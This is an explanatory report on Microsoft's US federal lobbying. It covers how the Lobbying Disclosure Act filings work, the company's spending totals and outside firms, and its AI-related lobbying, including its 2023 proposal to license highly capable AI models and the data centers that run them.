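# Microsoft's federal lobbying record and its AI policy agenda

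## How lobbying is disclosed, and what Microsoft has spent on lobbying and campaigns

Microsoft has lobbied the US federal government since the 1990s. It lobbies on taxes, trade, patents, immigration, cybersecurity and government purchasing, and since 2019 a growing share of its lobbying has concerned artificial intelligence. The company sells AI products, rents other developers the computing power to run their models, and was an early investor in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, so most federal rules on AI affect its business. It spends roughly $10 million a year on federal lobbying. Its employees and shareholders also fund a political action committee (PAC), which donates to candidates, and the company itself gives money to projects such as presidential inaugurations.

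Most of what the public knows about Microsoft's lobbying comes from filings required by the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995. Under the law, lobbyists and their employers must register and report what they spend and which issues and bills they work on. They do not have to disclose which side they took, so the filings can show that Microsoft lobbied on an AI bill but not whether it supported or opposed the bill.

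### What the law requires

Congress tightened the LDA in 2007. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure*, the amendments made disclosure more frequent and moved lobbyists who had filed on paper to electronic forms. Since 2008, lobbyists have filed reports quarterly instead of twice a year.

The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, lacks the force of law but explains how the two offices that receive lobbying reports interpret the statute. Under that interpretation, a paid advocate becomes a "lobbyist" for a client by making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least 20 percent of the time they work for that client on lobbying, over any three-month period. A company with lobbyists on its own staff must register once its lobbying costs pass $16,000 in a quarter. A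 lobbying, law or consulting firm that a company hires must register separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter.

A lobbying contact is a communication with a "covered" official on a client's behalf. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president, White House staff, top political appointees and senior military officers. Most of the career executives who run federal agencies are not covered, so a company can talk to some influential people without making a lobbying contact. Testimony before a congressional committee and comments filed in a public proceeding are also exempt, although anyone can read them.

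Each registrant then files a quarterly report called an LD-2. It contains:

- one or more general issue codes, such as TAX for taxation
- the specific issues, with bill numbers where there is a bill
- the chambers of Congress and the federal agencies that the lobbyists contacted
- the names of the lobbyists active on each general issue
- one dollar figure for the whole quarter

The guidance is fairly strict about the second item. A bill number alone is not enough, because a reader would have to look the bill up, and because a client may care about only one provision in a law of several hundred pages. The filer should describe the issue well enough that a member of the public can understand it from the report alone. But the filer does not have to state what the lobbyist asked for, and the form has no field for support or opposition, the officials a lobbyist met, or the dates of the meetings.

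The dollar figures in lobbying reports are estimates. An outside firm reports its income from the client, and a company with its own lobbyists reports its expenses. The law requires both to estimate in good faith and round to the nearest $10,000 once the amount reaches $5,000, so a firm that earned $5,700 reports $10,000. Microsoft reports more than $2 million a quarter, so rounding can change its total by about a quarter of one percent at most. The estimation method can make a bigger difference, because the guidance allows a company either to ask its staff what share of their time went to lobbying or to report the entire cost of its Washington office.

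Filers also do not split the figure by subject. In the first quarter of 2026 Microsoft reported $2,390,000 on its in-house report, the LD-2 it files for its own employees, according to Quiver Quantitative (2026), a financial data company that reproduces the filing's text. That sum paid for work on AI legislation, but also on robocalls, undersea cables, the taxation of Taiwanese residents and a high-speed rail line in the Pacific Northwest, and the filing does not show how much went to AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google in the lead. Any such total depends on how analysts assigned each report's money to AI.

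Lobbying reports disclose some activity only partly or not at all. Suppose Microsoft's president flies to Washington to argue about chip exports with the commerce secretary. If he spends less than a fifth of his time lobbying, his name does not appear in the report, though the company must include his plane ticket and part of his salary in its total. A strategist who plans the campaign but never contacts an official can also go unnamed, and if the advice is not meant to support any lobbying contact, the company leaves out its cost as well. The total also excludes most advertising. In an example from the guidance, a company that wants a bypass built pays one firm to help write a lobbying plan and another to place ads urging citizens to contact their representatives. The company counts the cost of the plan but not the media fees.

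Companies that choose to report under the tax code's definition of lobbying instead of the LDA's must include grassroots campaigns and lobbying of state and local officials. *Congress Updates LDA Guidance* (2010), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, confirms that grassroots campaigns are otherwise outside the LDA. Two companies that do identical work can therefore report different totals.

### Counting the same money twice

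When a company employs lobbyists and also hires outside firms, both the company and the firms file reports. Adding up these reports would count some money twice, because the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House require the company to include every payment to an outside lobbying firm in its own total, whether or not the firm reports the same money. The company must also ask each trade association it belongs to what share of its dues goes to lobbying, and include that share. Microsoft's *Transparency in public policy advocacy* (2018) states that the company's disclosures cover consultant fees, lobbying expenses and the part of trade association dues spent on advocacy.

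A company might spend $2 million on its own lobbyists and their office, $300,000 on one outside firm, $200,000 on another, and $100,000 on the lobbying share of its trade association dues. Its in-house report should show the correct total, $2.6 million. The two firms also file their own reports, for $300,000 and $200,000. Adding all three reports gives $3.1 million and counts $500,000 twice. Including the trade association's own report in an industry-wide total counts the $100,000 in dues twice as well.

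Published totals do seem to diverge in this way. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined lobbying of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the third quarter of 2026, up 23 percent from the second, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), from Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against money's influence in politics, gives second-quarter figures for the same three companies that add up to only $4.4 million. Adding outside firms' reports to the companies' own would produce a gap like this, although other differences in method could contribute.

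Legis1's lifetime total for Microsoft also looks inflated, and the true figure is probably well below it. The service, which tracks legislation, credits the company with more than $284 million in spending since 2003 and more than 1,800 lobbying disclosures. Microsoft itself would have filed fewer than a hundred regular in-house reports over that period, so most of those disclosures must be something else, very likely including outside firms' reports. The total averages about $12.5 million a year, which is more than Microsoft reports in recent years and above the $12 million top of the scale on the company's own chart for fiscal years 2009 to 2018.

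### Microsoft's totals since the antitrust case

Microsoft was slow to build up its lobbying for a company of its size, and it had only a small office in Washington until the late 1990s. In May 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued it for illegally protecting the monopoly of its Windows operating system, and for a time the company faced being split in two. Microsoft expanded its lobbying and political giving during the case and kept a large operation after the settlement.

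By 2013 Microsoft was among the biggest spenders on lobbying in its industry. It spent $2.2 million in the third quarter of that year, up from $1.9 million, according to The Verge Today's *Apple and facebook ramp up lobbying efforts but still trail google* (2013). Its spending was only slightly higher in the third quarter of 2024, at $2.5 million, according to Axios (2024), which describes Microsoft as one of the companies whose spending held fairly steady.

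Sources give two different totals for Microsoft's 2025 lobbying spending, about $9.36 million and $10.1 million. The lower total is very probably the sum of Microsoft's four in-house quarterly reports. Microsoft reported $2.57 million for the second quarter, according to Quiver Quantitative (2025), and $2.02 million for the third, according to Legis1. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) gives $2.4 million for the fourth. Those three quarters add up to $6.99 million, so a total of $9.36 million would leave $2.37 million for the first quarter, which is an ordinary amount for Microsoft.

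Raw Story attributes the higher figure, $10.1 million, to Issue One, which also found that it was 2 percent less than Microsoft spent in 2024. Issue One's figures for 2026 are also higher than the in-house ones. Its report *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) puts Microsoft's first-quarter spending at $2.6 million, about $200,000 more than the company itself reported. Issue One gives about $3 million for the second quarter, bringing the half-year total to $5.6 million. The Financial Times puts the total for the same six months at about $5 million, according to *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, an article on the Norwegian technology site Digi.no.

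Is Issue One double counting? I doubt it is the obvious kind that can explain this.

Issue One's figures probably include subsidiaries that file their own reports, rather than adding outside firms' fees on top. Adding those fees would inflate the figures for every company that hires such firms, but Issue One's first-quarter 2026 figures for Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI match those in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). For Google, Issue One gives $4.1 million and Axios $2.9 million, but Issue One counts the parent company, Alphabet. At Microsoft, LinkedIn would be an obvious candidate for a subsidiary included in the total.

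| Period | Microsoft's in-house reports | Issue One's count |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd quarter 2013 | $2.2 million | – |
| 3rd quarter 2024 | $2.5 million | – |
| Full year 2024 | – | about $10.3 million (worked back from 2025) |
| 1st quarter 2025 | about $2.37 million (inferred) | – |
| 2nd quarter 2025 | $2.57 million | – |
| 3rd quarter 2025 | $2.02 million | – |
| 4th quarter 2025 | $2.4 million | – |
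| Full year 2025 | about $9.36 million | $10.1 million |
| 1st quarter 2026 | $2.39 million | $2.6 million |
| 2nd quarter 2026 | about $2.6 million (inferred) | about $3 million |

The figure for the second quarter of 2026 is inferred by subtracting the first quarter's reported spending from the Financial Times's $5 million. Because that $5 million is rounded, the inferred figure could be off by a few hundred thousand dollars. Microsoft's third-quarter spending is known only to be below Meta's $5.9 million, which *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports was the most any Big Tech company spent.

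Small changes in the table mean little, because companies must count association dues in the quarter when they pay them. One large payment can raise a quarter's total and make the next quarter look low by comparison. The rise in the spring of 2026 may be the start of a longer increase, or it may only reflect when dues were paid.

Microsoft's lobbying spending has been roughly flat over the longer term and has fallen after inflation. It spent about as much in the first half of 2026 as in previous years, according to the Financial Times's reporting in Digi.no, even as AI bills, chip export rules and fights over data centers came before the federal government. Consumer prices rose by nearly 40 percent between the summers of 2013 and 2025, so the $2.2 million Microsoft spent in the summer quarter of 2013 equals about $3 million in 2025 money. It reported $2.02 million for the same quarter of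 2025. A single quarter is a limited basis for comparison, but the annual totals also suggest a decline. Prices rose by about 25 percent between 2019 and 2025, so the $10.1 million Microsoft spent in 2025 is worth about $8 million in 2019 dollars. Its spending has grown in real terms since 2019 only if it spent less than $8 million that year, and even its summer 2013 pace would have produced an annual total of $8.8 million.

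Microsoft's turn toward AI has not come with a bigger lobbying budget. The company seems to have added AI to its existing lobbying operation, presumably by moving people and attention from older issues. Outsiders cannot confirm this shift from the totals because they don't know how much the company spends on each issue.

### How other companies compare

Microsoft's flat lobbying spending is unusual among its peers. The 2013 figures come from The Verge Today, and the 2025 figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The 2026 column uses Axios for the other companies and the in-house report for Microsoft.

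| Company | 3rd quarter 2013 | 3rd quarter 2025 | 1st quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook in 2013) | $1.4 million | $5.8 million | $7.1 million |
| Amazon | $0.78 million | $4.4 million | $4.4 million |
| Google | $3.4 million | $3.6 million | $2.9 million |
| Microsoft | $2.2 million | $2.0 million | $2.4 million |
| Anthropic | – | – | $1.6 million |
| OpenAI | – | – | $1.0 million |

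In 2013 Microsoft spent more on lobbying than Facebook and Amazon combined. Both later overtook it, and much of their growth came before the AI boom. Nix and Brody (2019) reported in *Facebook and Amazon Set Lobbying Records* that Facebook spent $4.8 million in the third quarter of 2019, almost 70 percent more than a year earlier, as Washington stepped up its oversight of the tech giants. The main congressional antitrust inquiry of that period covered Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. Microsoft, which had been through its own antitrust case twenty years earlier, was not included and had less reason to raise its lobbying budget.

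AI developers' lobbying spending is now approaching Microsoft's. Anthropic, which only began federal lobbying in March 2024, spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, or about two-thirds of Microsoft's total in Issue One's count. Because AI makes up most of Anthropic's business but not most of Microsoft's, Anthropic may well spend more than Microsoft on AI policy alone, though the disclosed totals are not enough to confirm this.

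### The PAC and other political money

Campaign contributions fall under different rules from lobbying. Federal law bars a corporation from giving its own money to a candidate for Congress or the presidency, but the corporation may set up a political action committee (PAC), pay its running costs, and invite employees and shareholders to donate. The PAC can give a candidate up to $5,000 for a primary and another $5,000 for the general election. Microsoft's PAC reports to the Federal Election Commission under the number C00227546, and the commission publishes the PAC's receipts and its contributions to candidates of each party for every two-year election cycle.

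CalMatters' *Microsoft Corporation*, a profile in the California news organization's database of state politics, groups gifts from the company and the PAC under one heading, along with several spellings of both names. This is a sensible way to trace an organization's influence, but California allows corporate gifts to state candidates, within limits, so a combined total can mix shareholders' money with employees' voluntary donations.

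Microsoft paused all of its PAC's donations after the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. In February 2021, it announced that the PAC would give nothing for the whole 2022 election cycle to members of Congress who had voted against certifying the presidential electors. The ban also covered state officials and organizations that had supported those objections or suggested overturning the election. The announced terms did not extend the ban beyond 2022.

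Microsoft gave $1 million from its own treasury to the committee that organized Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration, twice what it gave for each of his first inauguration and Joe Biden's. That equals five weeks of Microsoft's lobbying spending. The company also pledged money for the new White House ballroom, one of Trump's priorities, as did Alphabet, Apple and Meta, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Neither gift went to a candidate's campaign or counts toward the PAC's totals, but both may buy goodwill with the officials who decide on AI policy.

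Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate that spending with candidates. Technology leaders put more than $190 million into super PACs for the 2026 midterm elections, according to Issue One, which does not break the sum down by donor. The total therefore does not show whether Microsoft contributed to an AI super PAC. A direct gift is unlikely because federal contractors may not contribute to super PACs, and Microsoft sells software and cloud services to the Pentagon and many other agencies. Executives may still give their own money, and a company can fund a nonprofit that spends on politics without naming its donors. Such a gift to a nonprofit might never appear in a public filing.

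## Who lobbies for Microsoft, and what its filings say about AI

Microsoft's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists 14 in-house lobbyists. Thirteen are on the page for computer-industry issues, which has most of the AI entries, and the other, Tom Roesser, appears only on the tax page. Most of the people who lobby for the company work at outside firms.

### The in-house team

It is hard to tell from the list who handles AI. An LD-2 has a separate page for each general issue, and nine of the 14 lobbyists appear on all 13 of Microsoft's pages. The filing therefore lists the same nine people for artificial intelligence, high-skilled immigration and a railway in the Pacific Northwest. The other five look more like specialists. Apart from Roesser, they are Allyson Knox, listed for computing, education and science; Paula Boyd, for computing and telecommunications; Paul Caron, for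 computing and the railway; and Danyelle Solomon, for computing alone.

Several of Microsoft's lobbyists used to work for congressional committees. According to Legis1, Daniel Lerner worked for the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Solomon and Jonathan Schwantes were counsel on the Senate Judiciary Committee. Frank Cavaliere was staff director of a Senate Commerce subcommittee. Rose Laughlin, who joined Microsoft's team in April 2025, held a senior job on the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which bills reach the House floor. Lerner's background would suit him to the annual defense bill and the Pentagon's use of AI, both of which Microsoft lobbies on, but it is a guess that he focuses on them, since the defense page lists all nine generalists.

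The team has not grown with the rise of AI. Microsoft's *Lobbying Report* (2018), filed with the U.S. Senate for the last quarter of 2017, named 15 people. Six of them were still on the team in 2026: Boyd, Caron, Cavaliere, Knox, Roesser and Fred Humphries.

### Outside firms

Most of the traceable outside fees run from $30,000 to $60,000 a quarter. Those are small sums for Microsoft, but it pays more than 24 firms, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft adds yet another lobbying firm to its double-digit roster*.

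Elevate Government Affairs earned $50,000 in the first quarter of 2025 for work on nine general issues, four of which included AI. One entry was AI and the workforce, and another was deepfakes. Elevate named six lobbyists. Robert Chamberlin and Samuel Whitehorn had been senior lawyers at the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of the Senate's technology legislation. Jeffrey Markey and David Marten had worked for members from Microsoft's home state, Markey for Representative Doc Hastings and Marten for Senator Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat. Marten's only listed issue was transportation, including high-speed rail.

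Ernst & Young also earned $50,000 in the second quarter of 2026. It lobbied on only two subjects, the global minimum tax negotiated through the OECD and "tax issues related to artificial intelligence". That last phrase could cover anything from write-offs for servers to a new tax on AI companies. One of the firm's two lobbyists, Ryan Abraham, was new to the account. He had worked for the Senate Finance Committee from 2004 to 2018, mostly as tax counsel.

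The table lists the firms with a known recent or continuing connection to Microsoft. Some of the information comes from Congress.wiki, a site that summarizes lobbying filings, and ProPublica, a news organization that republishes them. Only Ernst & Young and Rivendell have dated filings from the spring or summer of 2026. Congress.wiki gives totals without years, so some of the firms it lists may no longer work for Microsoft.

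| Firm | Fee or date | Subjects | Lobbyists' former posts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivendell Group | Signed on in August 2026, no fee listed | None listed | – | Legis1 |
| Ernst & Young | $50,000, 2nd quarter 2026 | Global minimum tax, AI tax issues | Senate Finance Committee | Firm's LD-2 |
| Elevate Government Affairs | $50,000, 1st quarter 2025 | AI, deepfakes, privacy, broadband, rail | Senate Commerce Committee, Energy Department, congressional offices | Firm's LD-2 |
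| Hollier & Associates | $30,000, 1st quarter 2025 | International tax, research tax credit | Chief of staff to Senator Mike Crapo | Firm's LD-2 |
| Michael Best Strategies | Client from March 2025 | – | – | Firm's registration |
| West Front Strategies | $60,000, 1st quarter 2024 | AI, cloud, children's privacy, antitrust | Senate Republican leadership, Senate Judiciary Committee, Justice Department | ProPublica |
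| Stewart Strategies and Solutions | $240,000 over four filings | AI, privacy, antitrust, broadband | – | Congress.wiki |
| Polaris Government Relations | About $260,000 over six filings | AI, cybersecurity, privacy | – | Congress.wiki |
| Traction Strategic | About $83,000 over five reports | Quantum computing, AI, non-disclosure orders | – | Congress.wiki |
| D&P Creative Strategies | About $250,000 over five filings | Immigration, surveillance, cybersecurity | – | Congress.wiki |
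| The Gibson Group | Client from January 2011 | Copyright, patents, cloud, AI | House Judiciary Committee, Justice Department | ProPublica |
| Venture Government Strategies | Client from April 2019 | – | – | Firm's registration |

The lobbyists' former posts fairly well match the committees that matter to Microsoft. Its tax lobbyists used to work for the Finance Committee or for Crapo, who became that committee's chairman in 2025. The firms that cover a broader range of technology issues employ people who worked for the Commerce and Judiciary committees. A former post suggests whom a lobbyist knows, but it doesn't show what the lobbyist asked for.

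The list is certainly incomplete. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that Microsoft paid outside firms more than $772,000 for AI-related lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. At $50,000 to $60,000 per firm, that would cover 13 to 15 firms, not counting any that lobby only on other subjects. These fees equal about a third of the total on Microsoft's in-house report for that quarter, which should already include them.

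### How many of them work on AI

*Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026), counted 63 AI lobbyists for Microsoft in 2025. Only the US Chamber of Commerce had more, with 91. Meta had 55, Amazon 48 and Google 45. The study searched House lobbying records for artificial intelligence, data centers, autonomous vehicles and a few related terms such as facial recognition, and counted everyone who matched at least once during the year. Microsoft listed 13 of its own people in mid-2025, so about 50 of the 63 must have worked for outside firms.

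Someone can count as an AI lobbyist in this sense and hardly ever discuss AI. The count also depends on how firms word their reports. In the last quarter of 2022, for example, West Front Strategies' computer-industry entry for Microsoft covered cybersecurity, supply chains, "emerging technologies", cloud computing and privacy. In the first quarter of 2023 the firm added the words "artificial intelligence", and its fee stayed at $60,000. A keyword search would count its lobbyists as AI lobbyists only from that quarter, even if they had already been discussing AI as an emerging technology.

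Keyword searches also miss some relevant lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that a company lobbying on data centers may write only "energy infrastructure" in its filings, which their search would not catch.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* measures AI lobbying by money rather than people. It adds up what outside firms earned on any report containing an AI-related keyword, including broad terms such as "big data", "internet of things" and "smart glasses". Because this method counts the whole fee, all $50,000 of Elevate's income would count as AI lobbying, including whatever part paid for work on broadband maps and railways. West Front's rewording would have added $240,000 a year to the AI spending it counts, without Microsoft paying any more.

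The same analysis leaves out in-house reports, so the $772,000 for early 2026 excludes the AI work of Microsoft's own staff. It also overstates what Microsoft paid those firms for AI work. It was still the largest sum any client paid. Coretsu, a startup that sells AI tools to the government, came second with $610,000, and Oprysko gives $490,000 for Anthropic and $330,000 for OpenAI.

Microsoft ranks near the top by both number of lobbyists and fees, so its rank is more believable than either number. But both measures rank a company higher if it hires many firms to cover long lists of issues, as Microsoft does.

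### AI in the in-house reports

Microsoft was already lobbying on AI in the last quarter of 2017. Its report for that quarter lists "Issues related to Artificial Intelligence (AI)" as one of 28 entries on the computer-industry page. The table compares that report with Microsoft's second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2025) to the U.S. Senate and its report for the same quarter of 2026.

| Subject | 4th quarter 2017 | 2nd quarter 2025 | 2nd quarter 2026 |
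|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | "Issues related to Artificial Intelligence (AI)" | Same entry, plus "including Facial Recognition" | Same as 2025, plus "AI Legislation" |
| AI bills and programs | None | CREATE AI Act, US AI Safety Institute | AI Ready Data Act, GUARD Act, AI Fraud Accountability Act |
| Deepfakes and digital replicas | None | TAKE IT DOWN Act, NO FAKES Act | NO FAKES Act |
| Military AI | None | Pentagon AI policy and adoption | Same as 2025 |
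| "Licensing, competition, trade, and government procurement" | Present, ending "in the software industry" | Present, without that ending | Same as 2025 |

Much of the text carries over from one quarter to the next, and some of it is out of date. All three reports list the EU-US Privacy Shield, an agreement on transferring personal data that the European Union's highest court struck down in 2020. In mid-2025 Microsoft listed the NO FAKES Act as S. 4875, its bill number from the previous Congress, which had ended in January. A repeated entry is therefore weak evidence that anyone lobbied on the subject that quarter, and a new or deleted entry is better evidence because somebody had to make the change.

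Microsoft's new AI entries in 2025 were mostly about research and testing. One was the CREATE AI Act, which would set up a permanent national program giving researchers access to computing power and data. Microsoft also lobbied on legal authorization and funding for the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested advanced models. The Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025, before Microsoft filed its report. The filings also list the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025 and makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Another listed bill, the NO FAKES Act, would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness.

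By early 2026, Microsoft's filings no longer listed the CREATE AI Act or the safety institute. The text that Quiver Quantitative reproduces from the first-quarter report lists the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companion chatbots for minors and require chatbot companies to check users' ages, and the AI Fraud Accountability Act, which targets scams that use AI. Microsoft added the AI Ready Data Act in the second quarter. Judging by its title, and by a separate entry for "AI Fraud and Open Data", that bill would make government data easier to use in AI systems.

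A reader has to go through the whole report to find these bills because the LDA has no issue code for AI. Microsoft listed the AI Ready Data Act under copyright and the other two under consumer issues.

"AI Legislation" is the vaguest of the new entries and may be the most important. It could refer to any AI bill in Congress, and it seems less detailed than the official guidance asks for. The list of agencies doesn't clarify it, because on the computer-industry page Microsoft lists 33 entries and then both chambers of Congress and 25 federal departments, agencies and offices, from the White House science office to the Postal Service, without showing which entries go with which bodies.

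### What the reports leave out

Neither Microsoft's 2025 nor its 2026 in-house report mentions AI licensing, preemption, a chip export bill or data centers. These are among the largest federal AI questions for the company, but those reports alone would not show that it had a view on any of them.

The word "licensing" appears at the top of the computer-industry page, in the entry "Licensing, competition, trade, and government procurement", but the entry doesn't mention permission to build AI models. It dates back to at least the 2017 report, years before Congress debated licenses for AI. In that report it ended with "in the software industry", so it began as a reference to the software business. Microsoft had dropped that ending by 2025. The shorter version could in principle cover AI licensing, but the general AI entries would be a more natural place for it.

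Preemption is a more striking omission. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on most state AI laws as part of H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, and the Senate removed it on July 1. Microsoft listed H.R. 1 in its report for that quarter, but only the tax provisions. Its lobbyists may have discussed the ban under the general AI entry, left it to trade associations, or stayed out of it. Legis1 says Microsoft "needs federal rules that preempt state patchwork regulation". That is a plausible reading of the company's interests, but it cannot have come from the filing.

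Chip exports could come under "U.S.-China Trade Relations" or under the annual defense bill, since members of Congress often attach unrelated measures to it. The entry closest to data centers is "Grid reliability, resilience and digitization". It does not necessarily concern them, because Microsoft had a similar entry in 2017, when it lobbied on a proposed rule about how to pay power plants for reliability.

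Other companies have been more explicit. The number of lobbyists whose reports mention data centers rose from 68 in 2022 to more than 400 in 2025, according to Tanglis and O'Grady. Microsoft can also work through trade groups. It belongs to the AI Infrastructure Coalition, which launched in November 2025 to promote data centers and their energy supply.

### OpenAI or ChatGPT?

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is one possible reason for its AI lobbying. Microsoft announced its first investment, of $1 billion, in July 2019. It announced another, reportedly worth $10 billion, in January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The partnership loosened in January 2025, when Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in exchange for a right of first refusal on new computing capacity. That October, OpenAI restructured its for-profit business, leaving Microsoft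 with a stake of about 27 percent in it.

Microsoft began lobbying on AI before its 2019 investment in OpenAI, so the investment cannot explain why the lobbying started. Microsoft's in-house report listed AI by the end of 2017. West Front added it in the third quarter of 2018, when Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was publicly calling for regulation of facial recognition. Another firm, Fidelis Government Relations, lobbied Congress and the White House on AI for Microsoft in early 2019. According to ProPublica, that contract ended in April, three months before the OpenAI deal.

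AI lobbying did not obviously increase after the deal, either. West Front dropped AI from its Microsoft reports after 2019 and did not mention it again for three years. Microsoft did continue some AI lobbying. Advanced Policy Consulting earned $30,000 in the second quarter of 2020, according to ProPublica, for work on subjects including facial recognition and AI's effect on the workforce. These early AI entries were about uses of the technology that had little to do with OpenAI's language models.

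The timing fits ChatGPT's release much better. West Front began listing AI again in the first quarter of 2023, the first full quarter after the release. Microsoft also made its second big investment in OpenAI that quarter, so Microsoft's filings alone are not enough to separate the two causes. Most other companies had no stake in OpenAI, which makes them a useful comparison. Across all clients, Tanglis and O'Grady counted 1,311 AI lobbyists in 2020, 1,269 in 2021 and 1,332 in 2022, then 2,210 in 2023 and 3,570 in 2025. Bloomberg Government's totals imply that outside firms earned about $30 million a year from AI-related work between 2019 and 2022, and about $100 million a year between 2023 and 2025.

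ChatGPT is therefore the more likely cause of any increase at Microsoft, though the evidence specific to the company is weak. West Front is only one of perhaps two dozen firms, and its "emerging technologies" entry may have covered AI in 2021 and 2022. There is also no Microsoft figure for earlier years to compare with the 63 lobbyists of 2025. Even a full set of yearly figures might not show whether ChatGPT had an effect. If Microsoft kept its general AI entry through those years, a keyword search would have counted most of its in-house team both before and after ChatGPT, and only the outside firms could have raised the count.

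The later changes to the partnership have had no visible effect on the filings. Microsoft's AI entries did change between mid-2025 and early 2026, but the most specific new one, on the GUARD Act, has a simpler explanation, which is that senators only introduced the bill in October 2025.

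## Licensing of AI models, federal rules and state laws

In 2023 Microsoft said publicly, and in some detail, what it wanted from federal AI law, which its filings do not show. It asked Congress to require a government license for the most capable AI models and for the data centers that run them. By 2025 Microsoft had left licensing off its list of priorities for Congress, and the debate in Washington had shifted to whether states could regulate AI at all.

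### What Microsoft asked for in 2023

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that the most powerful AI models should require a license. Microsoft endorsed his proposal on May 25 in its policy paper *Governing AI*, which also proposed a second license, for data centers.

Most AI would have needed neither license. Microsoft wanted existing law to cover ordinary applications, so a bank that used AI to screen mortgage applicants would still have to follow anti-discrimination laws. The model license was for a small group of "highly capable" models. These can do many tasks without special training, as GPT-4 could, and even their developers cannot fully predict what they will be able to do.

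Deciding which models belong in that group is harder. Microsoft suggested starting with compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as a practical stand-in for capability. It admitted that this measure is imperfect, since better algorithms let developers do more with less compute. It therefore wanted to switch before long to testing what a model can do in areas that matter for safety and security, but it gave no numerical threshold for either measure.

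A developer above the threshold would have had to:

1. notify the regulator before a large training run
2. assess the model's risks, looking especially for dangerous or unexpected abilities
3. have both its own and outside experts test the model before release
4. limit the release according to the remaining risk and how well users and regulators could manage it
5. monitor the model afterward and share important safety findings with the regulator

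The paper covered licenses both to develop and to deploy a model. At a hearing that September, Senator Jon Ossoff asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, which step would need the license. Smith answered that it should mostly be "a license to deploy", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), the official record of the hearing. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of a new Boeing plane, which is required before an airline can fly it. For training, he suggested only that developers might have to tell an independent authority when a run began and ended. Under that version, a company would have to pay to train a model before learning whether it could sell it.

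Data center operators would have needed their own license to run these models, which would have required meeting standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design. Microsoft also listed continuing duties, some of them tentative. Operators would have had to protect the models from attack, check the identity of customers with sensitive uses, and perhaps report any computing job that looked like a large training run. Developers would have had to use a licensed data center.

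The same license applied to AI that controls critical infrastructure such as a power grid. Microsoft wanted developers to build "safety brakes" into those systems so that people could shut them off, with a backup at the data center in case the first brake failed. Smith (2023) conceded in his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, that few AI systems had that kind of control yet.

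Microsoft wanted a new federal agency to run this system but did not say where in the government it should sit. At the launch of the paper, Smith compared the agency to the regulators of cars and aviation, according to Communications Daily's *Microsoft President Smith Wants AI Regulator* (2023). Existing agencies would have kept responsibility for their own fields. Smith told the Senate in September that the Food and Drug Administration should go on approving drugs and would need its own AI expertise.

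### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced their own licensing plan on September 8, 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog. The plan was an outline rather than a bill. Smith testified before their subcommittee four days later and backed the plan's licensing regime, though he said many details still needed work. The table compares Microsoft's proposals with the text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal.

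| | Microsoft | Blumenthal and Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| Models that need a license | A small number of highly capable models | Sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition |
| Main conditions | Notice of large training runs, risk assessment, testing, monitoring | Risk management, testing before release, data governance, reports of harmful incidents |
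| Data centers | Separate license | No license mentioned |
| Regulator | New agency | Independent oversight body with power to audit, possibly alongside state attorneys general |
| Liability | Existing law for applications, and a replacement for Section 230 suited to AI | Private lawsuits, and no Section 230 protection for AI |

Section 230 shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Smith agreed that AI needed something different, but his written testimony did not take up the senators' proposal for private lawsuits.

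The senators wanted licensing to cover more than Microsoft's paper had proposed. Smith moved partway toward their position at the hearing, where he supported licenses for high-risk uses as well as advanced models. The two plans also differed on how closely the industry should work with its regulator. Microsoft offered to help governments choose the threshold, write the requirements and enforce them. The senators wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff to keep the industry from capturing it.

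### Who would have gained from licensing?

Critics said that licensing would protect the companies already in the lead. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, argued against licensing the same month, warning that it would entrench a few incumbents at the expense of smaller and open-source developers. In October 2023, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, accused some large technology companies of playing up fears of human extinction to win rules that would hurt their open-source competitors.

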